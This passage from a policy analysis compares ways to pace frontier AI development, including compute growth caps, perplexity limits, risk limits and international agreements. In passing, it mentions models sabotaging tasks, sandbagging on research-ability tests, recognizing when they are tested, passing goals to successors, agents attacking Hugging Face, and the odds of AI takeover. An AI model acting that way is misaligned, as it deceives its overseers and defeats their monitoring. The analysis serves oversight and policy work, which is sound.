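| Fixed ceiling on runs | 39x | Methods that need large runs |
| Growth cap of 0.2 OOM on runs | 39x | Fewer, since runs have grown sixfold |
| Plan A, data centers intact | 630x | Algorithms the governments have forbidden |
| Plan A, new data centers destroyed | 1x | The same forbidden algorithms |
| Limit on chip supply | 1x | Few, since developers already use them |

A fixed ceiling and a growth cap leave the same stock of chips. The cap's advantage is that the size of the next model jumps sixfold instead of 39-fold. That doesn't slow an intelligence explosion, whose speed depends on all the compute available for running AI researchers and their experiments. If the cap sustains investment better than the ceiling, it may even leave more chips for an intelligence explosion.

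The overhang is therefore a reason to prefer a growth cap to a fixed ceiling if the main danger is a sudden increase in the size of models, the limit is likely to end abruptly and companies would keep buying chips under either rule. If the main danger is an intelligence explosion after the limit fails, the overhang is a reason to restrict the supply of chips, but only if scarce compute slows algorithmic research and governments can find most secret projects. If scarce compute doesn't slow that research, better software could set off an explosion on existing chips. If governments are confident of keeping an agreement, the overhang is a poor reason to choose any of these designs over another.

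Governments could also limit training runs and chips together. If the hardware available to developers and the largest permitted run both grew by 58% a year (k = g), no gap would open between the two. If the limit then ended abruptly, developers would have no stock of unused chips and could train larger models only as fast as factories supplied new chips.

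## Raising the limit when safety evidence allows

A growth cap rises when a date arrives, whether or not anyone has learned to make larger models safe. Evidence-based release is a fixed ceiling until developers meet a stated safety condition and an allowance for larger runs afterwards. If the limit rises by a factor of s each time developers meet a condition, then after n conditions it is

C_0·s^n

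If s is 10 and developers meet a condition every five years, the limit rises by an average of 58% a year, the same as under a growth cap of 0.2 OOM a year. If they meet none in ten years, the limit stays the same, while the growth cap allows a hundredfold increase in compute.

Raising the limit in one large step would let developers use any overhang at once. If the largest clusters grow 2.5-fold a year, developers will have enough chips for a tenfold jump after two and a half years. A government could avoid this by raising the limit gradually once developers meet the condition, for instance by 0.2 OOM a year until it reaches the next threshold.

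### OpenAI's proposals

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed limits of this kind for the whole industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should compare their progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to set shared safety standards. They would promise not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people could better understand and monitor what AI systems do. His example of a suitable milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026).

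Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he bases this partly on OpenAI's experience in mathematics. The company had been giving its models unsolved problems for over a year when, after one upgrade, they began answering long-standing questions one after another. He thinks AI research could change as abruptly. He also expects current methods of auditing models to become less effective as models get better at recognizing when they are being tested. He thinks AI will probably help with safety research too, but not fast enough to keep up.

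The proposal is still an outline. Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a starting date, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes. He also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

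On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a related proposal for "evolving limits". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the proposal would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the earliest threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can monitor the models. Altman and Brockman also want a limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. That limit could rise as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable.

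The limit on how far machines may exceed people would apply even if the safety research succeeded completely, because Altman and Brockman think a perfectly aligned system could still be too far beyond human understanding for anyone to control. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they don't think AI companies alone should set this limit. They favour basing thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. But no perplexity score corresponds to human intelligence, so perplexity can rank models without showing how far any of them is from a person.

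### What perplexity measures

When a language model predicts text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity depends on how much probability it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. For a test text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a score of zero would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty.

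OpenAI measured its published scores on parts of its internal codebase that it kept out of the training data. The table lists abilities that OpenAI associates with particular scores. The last column converts each score to a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Model or stage | Ability that OpenAI reports or expects | Typical probability |
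|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| Below 0.80 | Later models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| 0.76 | The upgraded model | Solutions to open mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Expected next | Unknown | 50 to 51% |

Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these scores, and that OpenAI may not be testing for whatever appears next. A first limit slightly above 0.70 would keep developers out of that range until they had better monitoring. Mowshowitz cautions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the sequence doesn't prove lower perplexity caused the mathematical results, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

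A limit on perplexity has an important advantage over a limit on FLOP. In a common form of the scaling laws, a model's log-perplexity is

loss = E + B/(A·C)^α

where A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute, E is the lowest loss any model could reach, and B and α are constants that researchers fit to data. Anyone who fixes the loss also fixes A·C, which is effective compute. If a new algorithm doubles A, the developer reaches the limit with half the compute. A perplexity limit therefore tightens in the same way as Yudkowsky's ratchet, but nobody has to estimate how fast algorithms are improving. A METR employee, speaking personally, makes a similar point in Mowshowitz's survey of reactions: perplexity is a better basis for pacing than compute alone because much of the acceleration comes from more efficient use of compute.

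A perplexity limit would be harder for outsiders to enforce than a FLOP limit. An inspector can estimate FLOP from the number of chips and the length of the run, but needs access to the model and a test text to measure perplexity. Developers track loss throughout training and can forecast it from smaller runs, so an honest developer could stop before crossing the limit. As algorithms improved, though, a dishonest developer could cross it on ever smaller clusters, which is also a problem for a falling FLOP ceiling.

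### The weaknesses of a perplexity limit

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* quotes in full. One is that developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores aren't directly comparable. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same code equally well, but the first model's tokens average four characters and the second's average three. If the first scores 0.8, the second scores 0.6, because it spreads the same total uncertainty over more tokens. Regulators could correct for this by measuring uncertainty per byte of text.

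Microsoft has shown that companies can compare their models when they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores are comparable because both companies divide text into tokens the same way. An industry standard would need a test text that no developer had trained on, which would be hard to maintain because anyone who obtained the text could train a model to predict it.

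Another weakness is that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. In defense of the measure, Pachocki argues that progress on it tends to bring new abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test. That makes it useful as an early warning, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model can help design a weapon still has to test for that directly.

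Equal steps in perplexity are hard to interpret because the minimum, E, is unknown. Suppose α is 0.15 and a regulator lowers the permitted score from 0.80 to 0.70. Developers would need about 15 times more effective compute to reach the new limit if the minimum is 0.50, and about 100 times more if it is 0.60. Pachocki expects that as models approach the minimum, small improvements in the score will bring larger gains in intelligence. The steps between successive limits would therefore have to shrink, and nobody knows how quickly.

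The most serious weakness is that perplexity reflects only pre-training. Reasoning at length makes a model much more capable without reducing its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so a limit at GPT-4's level would have done little to prevent the progress made in between.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index from its release date and the perplexity of its base model (the model before post-training). At constant perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. About half of the progress (95% interval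 35 to 75%) therefore did not depend on lower perplexity.

If that applies to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it applies so neatly, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into post-training. He also found about the same result whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other material. This partly answers the researcher Toby Ord, who suspected that OpenAI's curve looks steep because recent models train on more code.

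A limit on total training FLOP would cover some of what a perplexity limit misses, if it counted reinforcement learning. The two could work together, with the perplexity limit restricting pre-training and the FLOP limit restricting post-training. Neither would restrict the compute a finished model uses to answer a question.

### Amodei's speed limit

On the same day as Altman and Brockman's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his second essay on pacing. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development, mainly because he fears that AI models may soon be able to build more powerful successors without people. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from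 November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters.

The 14-day wait would have little effect at the present pace. When training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises by about 6% in two weeks. A company that takes four months to produce each new generation of models would lose about a tenth of its speed. But if AI systems shortened that cycle to two weeks, the wait would double it, and no company observing the rule could produce more than 26 generations a year. AI Futures Project suggests requiring models used in research to be at least nine months old, which works the same way but is a wait about 20 times longer.

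The wait ends after 14 days regardless of the test results, so it only leaves time for evidence to appear. The six-week delay is closer to evidence-based release because Anthropic tied it to particular safety work. Either measure would count as a condition only if the company said which results would make it wait longer.

### Slowing down when danger appears

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded to the AI company employees' open letter on pacing with a report proposing an "if-then" version of pacing that starts from the opposite default. Governments would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, or making further automation safer by improving the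 models or strengthening society's defences.

Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does now, but without the series of sudden jumps that is IFP's main worry. IFP gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose release marked a large advance in cybersecurity abilities, and imagines advances of that size arriving every week or every day.

IFP hopes that concrete thresholds would let people with different forecasts agree on a policy. As with the minimum age for research models, people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development should expect the rule to be a small burden. Those who expect a sudden acceleration would have a response ready.

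The difference from Pachocki's proposal matters most when evidence is missing. IFP's rule lets development continue until someone shows that it has become dangerous, while Pachocki's stops development at the limit until someone shows that it is safe to continue. The available evidence is often unclear. For example, IFP reports that Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If the threshold were a speed-up in general capabilities, people could already disagree about whether companies had crossed it.

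### A limit on risk

AI Futures Project would eventually have governments regulate risk directly. Governments would appoint several independent assessors and give them as much access to each company as its employees have. The assessors would estimate the chance that the company's operations would cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below a maximum. The group considers this the ideal system if governments can run it well, but expects it to take longer to prepare than rules on compute.

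Its example of a maximum is about 1% a month. The group supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to get from fully automating programming to surpassing top experts at almost every intellectual task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It estimates that assessments and safeguards could reduce that chance to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each carry a monthly risk of r for 18 months and any one of them could cause the disaster,

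1 − (1 − r)^(3 × 18) = 0.40

which gives an r of 0.94%, or roughly 1%. At full speed the same formula gives 2.5%. The answer depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. If slower development stretched it to 30 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.57% a month to keep the total at 40%. The group would allow more than the average in some months, because it expects the early ones to be safer than the later ones.

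The group admits that this maximum is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk is about one in 73,000 per hour, and the outcome would be much worse. The figure is what the group thinks the United States could achieve alone. The maximum could fall if China adopted similar rules, or rise if China sped up.

A limit on risk gives companies more ways to comply than a limit on compute does. A company might switch to an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but easier to monitor. If the company caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor, it could withdraw that model until it had a remedy. Both measures would lower the company's assessed risk and let it continue other work. Under a compute limit, neither would increase the company's allowance.

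### Three years of delay, early or late

AI Futures Project's main objection to a constant slowdown is that most of the added time comes while AI is relatively weak, rather than near the dangerous levels where the group thinks extra time is most useful. If the United States slows down alone, it also has little time to use, because the group estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American companies stopped.

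Suppose AI becomes dangerous at 6.9 times the training compute of Grok 4, or about 3.5×10^27 FLOP, and algorithms don't improve. Without a limit, developers reach that level in 1.2 years at the recent growth rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Under a growth cap of 0.2 OOM a year, they reach it in 4.2 years, three years later. A government could produce the same delay by letting training compute grow freely to just below the dangerous level and then holding it there for three years. The table shows the largest permitted run as a multiple of Grok 4's training compute.

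| Years after the start | Growth cap | Free growth, then a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| 4.2 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Under the growth cap, the best models are within a factor of two of the dangerous level for 1.5 years. With free growth and a late stop, they are that close for 3.4 years, which gives researchers more time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. The public can also use stronger models up to three years sooner. If the obstacle to safety is a research problem that appears only in very capable models, the late stop makes better use of the same three years.

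The growth cap is more useful for slower kinds of preparation. Employers, schools and courts would have 2.7 years before models got within a factor of two of the dangerous level, instead of about nine months. AI Futures Project adds that time at lower capability levels may be valuable when companies protect their models poorly, because thieves and imitators have less to copy. It also says that governments that start early learn how to slow AI down and set a precedent for doing so again.

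A late stop also requires someone to recognise the dangerous level before developers pass it. If the real level were half as high as expected, developers whose compute grew freely would pass it about five months before the planned stop. Even if the estimate were correct, the largest training run would grow 2.2-fold while a government took six months to act, compared with 1.26-fold under the growth cap. The government would therefore have to start deciding early, when the evidence of danger was weaker. AI Futures Project accepts that a government planning to wait might change its mind, or might not agree that AI had reached the milestone until it had passed more dangerous ones.

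The group is confident that aggressive slowing should begin around the time companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. Members' median estimates of when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Some clearly prefer starting aggressive slowing now, while others think that would be neutral or only slightly good. All of them support a moderate trial now, so that governments have some practice before they need to slow AI more sharply.

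If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute would reach the dangerous level after about nine months without a limit and 15 months under the growth cap, so the cap would delay it by only about six months. A stop defined by capability would still last three years, provided it also covered post-training and further advances in methods. To get three years from a growth cap, the regulator would have to adjust the limit for better algorithms, as Nardo proposed.

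### Who judges the evidence

Every rule in this section except Amodei's 14-day wait requires someone to decide whether a condition has been met. Companies would have billions of dollars at stake in that decision, and AI Futures Project expects them to press assessors to find their systems safe. It admits that institutions that can resist this pressure are hard to build. A badly run assessment could be worse than none if governments relied on it and abandoned rules that are harder to manipulate.

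Having several assessors only partly protects against a company winning one of them over. Suppose four assessors put a company's monthly risk at 1.2%, and a fifth, whom the company has won over, puts it at zero. With equal weights, the average is 0.96%, below a maximum of 1%. The median would still be 1.2%. The group would at least use the same weights for every company, so that officials could not favour one company by giving more weight to assessors friendly to it.

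It would take a long time to learn from experience that the risk estimates were wrong. Suppose assessors estimate that three companies each carry a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe each month. If they are right, there is a 70% chance that a year passes without one. If the true risk is 3% per company, the chance is still 33%. A year without catastrophe is therefore only about twice as likely if the assessors are right, so it would be weak evidence for their estimate. METR already publishes risk assessments of frontier companies, but without the numerical estimates this system would need.

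Officials could also abuse their discretion. AI Futures Project warns that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. It considers compute rules safer here because they apply equally to all frontier companies. A company might still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but others can check whether it exceeded its allowance. Altman and Brockman want shared standards that regulators can apply consistently, but they acknowledge, according to Infobae, that interpreting them will take some judgement.

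This is a strong argument for compute limits where courts and regulators are weak. It is somewhat weaker when a compute rule allows exceptions, because an official who can exempt safety research, medical models or particular algorithms from a FLOP ceiling has nearly as much room for favouritism as a risk assessor. IFP would reduce reliance on companies' own claims by giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, at least $84 million a year and the authority to advise senior officials directly.

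Companies could also manipulate the measurements. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite however capable it was. An inspector could probably expose this trick by briefly training the model on ordinary text, but there may be subtler ones. Companies might also train a model to do badly on tests of AI research ability. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could often catch this by fine-tuning the model on research tasks and using other AI systems to search the company's records for signs of such training.

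### A condition that developers never meet

If developers never meet the condition, a limit that rises only with safety evidence becomes a permanent ceiling. That could happen under Pachocki's proposal, because he expects monitoring to get harder as models improve. His example milestone also assumes somebody will invent a successor to current monitors, which nobody can guarantee.

Supporters can reply that the limit should hold if nobody can monitor larger models. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that makes people lose control of their future, and they want every frontier company to make the same commitment. A company that accepts this has no grounds to object if the condition for raising the limit stays unmet. But companies might abandon the limit if they privately expect it to rise within a few years and it doesn't, so the drafters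 should say from the start that it could stay in place indefinitely.

A vague condition for raising the limit is likely to cause trouble, because companies could claim to have met it. A more precise condition could require a monitor to miss fewer than 1% of a model's attempts at sabotage. Testers could establish this with 95% confidence if the monitor caught every one of about 300 attempts. That number is manageable, but the attempts would have to resemble what the model would do outside a test. If models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, a perfect score may prove little, and researchers might have to invent a harder test.

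The reward for meeting the condition also affects how much safety research companies do. If one company's monitoring breakthrough raises a common limit, its competitors gain as much as it does, so each company has a reason to leave the expensive research to others. If each company has to qualify separately, the first to succeed may train a larger model before its rivals, which encourages safety research but gives that company a lead. Governments could share the cost by paying for monitoring research that every developer may use.

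### When governments disagree

Another problem with an international limit is that governments may interpret the same evidence differently. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for describing in detail how the United States and China could watch and destroy each other's data centers while saying almost nothing about how they would decide what to permit. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning while people use them. American regulators think this is unsafe, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents bargain, make threats and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban.

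The critic argues that agreements exist to replace this kind of bargaining with narrower rules, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. Governments would hesitate to let a rival cripple their economy without first knowing how they would settle disagreements. Nuclear deterrence has a clear warning sign because radar can detect missiles, but identifying a dangerous advance in AI would depend on the opinion of experts, who often disagree. The critic also doubts that the two powers could easily agree on a procedure, since one acceptable to either power would tend to be unacceptable to the other.

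In reply, a member of AI Futures Project says the group debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design. The member argues that publishing all research and making both countries' data centers vulnerable would be better than the present situation, even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came. The critic answers that the lack of structure may lead governments to refuse to sign. A country less dependent on AI chips could also provoke the mutual destruction of data centers for its own advantage, even without an AI emergency.

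A calendar rule avoids most of these disputes because governments have to agree only once, on the starting level and the rate. Raising the limit based on evidence requires a new decision at every step, but negotiators could settle in advance what happens if governments disagree. The cautious choice is to leave the limit unchanged, which lets either country block an increase by refusing to accept the evidence. This makes a mistaken increase less likely, but it also gives a country that is behind an easy way to hold back the leader.

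## Whether slower growth keeps more goodwill than a hard stop

Any limit on training compute depends on goodwill, meaning the willingness of developers, voters, legislators and other states to accept it and keep complying. One argument for a growth cap is that it would keep more goodwill than a freeze. Its premises are that a growth cap is less of a burden than a freeze on the people it binds, that fewer of them will therefore oppose or evade it, and that a mild limit that lasts gains more useful time than a strict one that collapses.

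### What each limit would cost

A growth cap restricts developers less than a freeze at the same starting level, but not by much. If training compute would otherwise grow by 0.7 OOM a year, a freeze removes all of that growth and a cap of 0.2 OOM a year removes 71% of it. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of how task length rises with effective compute implies that, if algorithms didn't change, three years of unrestricted growth would let models complete tasks almost nine times as long, compared with almost twice as long under the cap. A developer under the cap would still have a somewhat better model to sell each year, which could matter a great deal to its investors.

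The public would lose less under a freeze than the word suggests, because governments could stop companies from building more powerful AI while everyone kept using today's models. Rodriguez (2026), host of an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, notes that many people who hear "slow down AI" imagine someone switching off ChatGPT. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects even AI frozen at its present level to change the world as much as the internet did, over about 20 years.

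Other rules in the same package can cost companies more than the limit itself. Plan A, for instance, lets compute grow but makes companies publish their research. Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, compared the plan to the worst kinds of central planning. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, from AI Futures Project, rejects that description but accepts that the plan would dramatically cut AI companies' profits compared with an unrestricted race. A company with valuable secrets might prefer a freeze that let it keep them.

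### Developers and the two open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company less than four months later. Later that year, advocates of a moratorium complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had portrayed their position as extreme.

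The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 had a much warmer reception. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed it at launch, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities and promised that "progress will still seem fast". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

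This contrast is weak evidence that milder proposals meet less opposition, because the signatories asked for different things. In 2023 they wanted companies to stop immediately at a named level, while in 2026 they wanted governments to become able to slow development. The danger had also become easier to see. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Those events might also have made him more receptive to a freeze in 2026 than in 2023.

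The companies also didn't endorse a number. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's fully supported Amodei's plan. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but that promise doesn't restrict compute. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Altman said that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid, though slower than it could be. A company could hold all of these positions and still oppose a growth cap of 0.2 OOM a year.

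Investors have given a small sign that they tolerate short delays. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, on the November day it announced its 14-day wait and its training delay. They would more likely have fallen if investors had expected serious damage. But many things move a share price in a single day, and Amodei was also proposing a law that would make his competitors wait 60 to 90 days. The rise is also weak evidence of how investors would treat a limit lasting several years.

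A developer's willingness to comply probably depends more on what its rivals do than on the permitted growth rate. Rodriguez describes how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and testing, then released the model even though outside testers could not tell whether it was safe. OpenAI's safety framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Either a freeze or a growth cap would remove much of this competitive pressure if it covered every frontier company.

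Smaller companies may object to who writes the rule. According to AP, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in response to Amodei's essay that the plan would let a few powerful companies in one country set the standards and the speed for everyone. He also opposed exempting those companies from antitrust law so that they could coordinate. Raising the permitted growth rate would not address either complaint.

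### What voters have been asked

Rodriguez says that two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. She doesn't give the question's wording or the sample size. The figure shows that many people would welcome some kind of slowdown, but they could want anything from slightly slower progress to a complete stop.

A survey experiment could compare support for the two policies. Researchers would randomly assign people to be asked about either a law allowing the largest training runs to grow by 58% a year or a law allowing no growth, with the same description of risks and benefits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 55% support, they would need about 1,500 people for each version. They should also ask whether people would still support the law after three years without an accident, because the argument for a growth cap is about lasting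 support.

If progress still seems fast, as Amodei promises, voters who wanted AI to slow down might conclude that the government had done nothing, especially under the growth cap. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year without a limit, 4.7-fold under the cap and threefold under a freeze. Voters would see noticeably better models every year in all three cases. A limit that few people notice provokes little opposition, but not many people will defend it when a company lobbies against it.

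Many voters would never hear about the difference between slower growth and a stop. Mowshowitz quotes an Axios reporter who summarised Plan A as advice to "slow everything down". Semafor called the plan a temporary pause in frontier research, even though compute keeps growing throughout the scenario. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers", but supporters of faster AI development criticised the plan anyway. A plan for slower growth may attract the same opposition as a pause if news reports describe it as one.

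### Legislators and the risk of a crude ban

Legislators may be more willing to impose a hard stop than supporters of gradual limits assume. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues warn that a backlash against AI could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centers. They want governments to prepare more careful rules before that happens. Their warning assumes that public anger could make a crude, strict law easier to pass than a complicated, mild one.

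The group would not currently recommend a freeze or a growth cap. One of its tests for a policy is whether it would have few drawbacks, or clear benefits, even if AI never automates AI research. A cap of 0.2 OOM a year fails that test because it would restrict training from the first day, whether or not research sped up. The group prefers more transparency, better government expertise and research into verification, and it isn't certain that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the drawbacks.

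Several bills before Congress take a similarly mild approach. As Fist and colleagues describe them, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would, among other things, require developers to report on catastrophic risks from models they use internally and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A bill from June would require incident reports for internal models that can speed up AI development. These bills show that legislators are interested in oversight, but we can't tell from them how many would vote for a limit on compute, or which kind they would choose.

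### Washington and Beijing

Amodei expects governments to accept a slowdown more readily than a stop. AP sets out his four levels of international agreement, from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; model testing before release; a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves; and a substantial slowdown in overall development, or even a pause. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent.

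How much a country gives up depends on what its rival does. Suppose two countries start with equal training runs and one secretly keeps increasing its runs by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. After two years, its largest run is 25 times the size of its rival's if the rival observes a freeze, and ten times the size if the rival observes the growth cap. The honest country is less exposed under the cap, but the gap is still large.

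Even if both countries comply, the leader loses part of its advantage. A country one order of magnitude ahead, like the developer in the earlier example, would lose its lead in two years under a common cap of 0.2 OOM a year and in about 17 months under a common freeze. Amodei would try to prevent this with restrictions on chip exports, better protection against theft and measures to stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

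Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed the proposal. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within 72 hours of the essay's publication and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He also said that whoever wins AI wins. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

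These responses suggest that a milder request is not enough to win over rival states. Trump objected to losing a race, and Beijing objected to an arrangement it thought would favour America. Limiting growth to 0.2 OOM a year addresses neither objection. However, both governments were reacting to an essay by an American executive who also wanted to restrict China's access to chips, and they might respond differently to a draft treaty with equal obligations. There is also no comparable reaction to a proposed freeze to compare with theirs.

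The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of an AI race, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that helps explain the reactions. Two players each choose whether to race or pause, based on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. In one outcome, which the researchers call Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it. In the model, this ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If real governments behave similarly, a shared fear of losing control would do more to help an agreement than allowing faster compute growth.

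### How long the milder limit must last

The premise that a mild limit gains more time can be made exact. Suppose training compute would grow by u OOM a year without a limit, and a limit allows r OOM a year for L years. At the end, compute is (u − r) × L OOM below its old path, so developers are behind by

delay = L × (u − r)/u

years. Under a freeze at the frontier, r is zero and the delay equals L. A growth cap therefore has to last u/(u − r) times as long to gain the same delay. The table shows how long it must last to match a three-year freeze, first at the recent growth rate and then if unrestricted growth slowed to the rate at which the leading AI supercomputers have improved.

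| Growth cap (OOM a year) | Years needed if u = 0.7 | Years needed if u = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 5.3 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 7 | No delay at any length |

Algorithmic progress shortens the delay under both limits in the same proportion, so it doesn't change these ratios. The formula assumes that developers don't catch up afterwards. If they could use accumulated chips to return to the old path immediately, neither limit would leave a lasting delay.

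At the recent growth rate, a cap of 0.2 OOM a year needs to last only 1.4 times as long as a freeze to gain the same amount of time. A limit with a constant yearly chance of collapse, c, lasts 1/c years on average. If a freeze had a 30% chance of collapsing each year, the cap would gain more time on average as long as its own yearly chance was below about 21%, so the difference in goodwill would not have to be enormous. But if unrestricted growth slowed to 0.4 OOM a year, the cap's yearly chance of collapse would have to be below 15%.

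How long a limit has to last depends partly on how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks that spending even an extra year or two on making models behave as intended, before AI reaches critical levels, could greatly reduce the risk. A growth cap of 0.2 OOM a year would gain that time in 1.4 to 2.8 years, less than one American presidential term. Kokotajlo isn't sure that even a decade would be enough. To gain ten years, a freeze would have to last ten years and the cap 14, through at least three presidential elections. Neither limit is likely to survive that long unless its support outlasts the government that introduced it.

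### Plan A and Plan S

The AI Futures Project gives the most detailed comparison of slower growth with a near-total stop. Its alternative to Plan A is Plan S, for "shut it all down", in which governments halt AI development for an unspecified time. In the group's account, all major nations ban AI research, computer scientists come to see it much as biologists see human cloning, and progress becomes at least ten times slower.

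Kokotajlo's main objection to Plan S is that it probably wouldn't last, and that AI development would return to full speed once it broke down. He also worries that if public development stops completely, a secret project will eventually overtake it. Under Plan A, governments can adjust the speed of the public projects to keep them ahead, although these projects can't go too fast, because the secret project is probably stealing their methods. Keeping this lead could help an agreement last, since a government confident that it is ahead of any cheat has less reason to leave.

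Plan A also gives voters money. In the scenario, each citizen's dividend from permit auctions reaches $45,000 in 2032. Paying that to all 340 million or so Americans would cost about $15 trillion a year, roughly half of today's American output. This fits the plan's other figures, since 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion. Voters who received such a payment would have a strong personal reason to defend the agreement, whereas a shutdown would produce nothing comparable.

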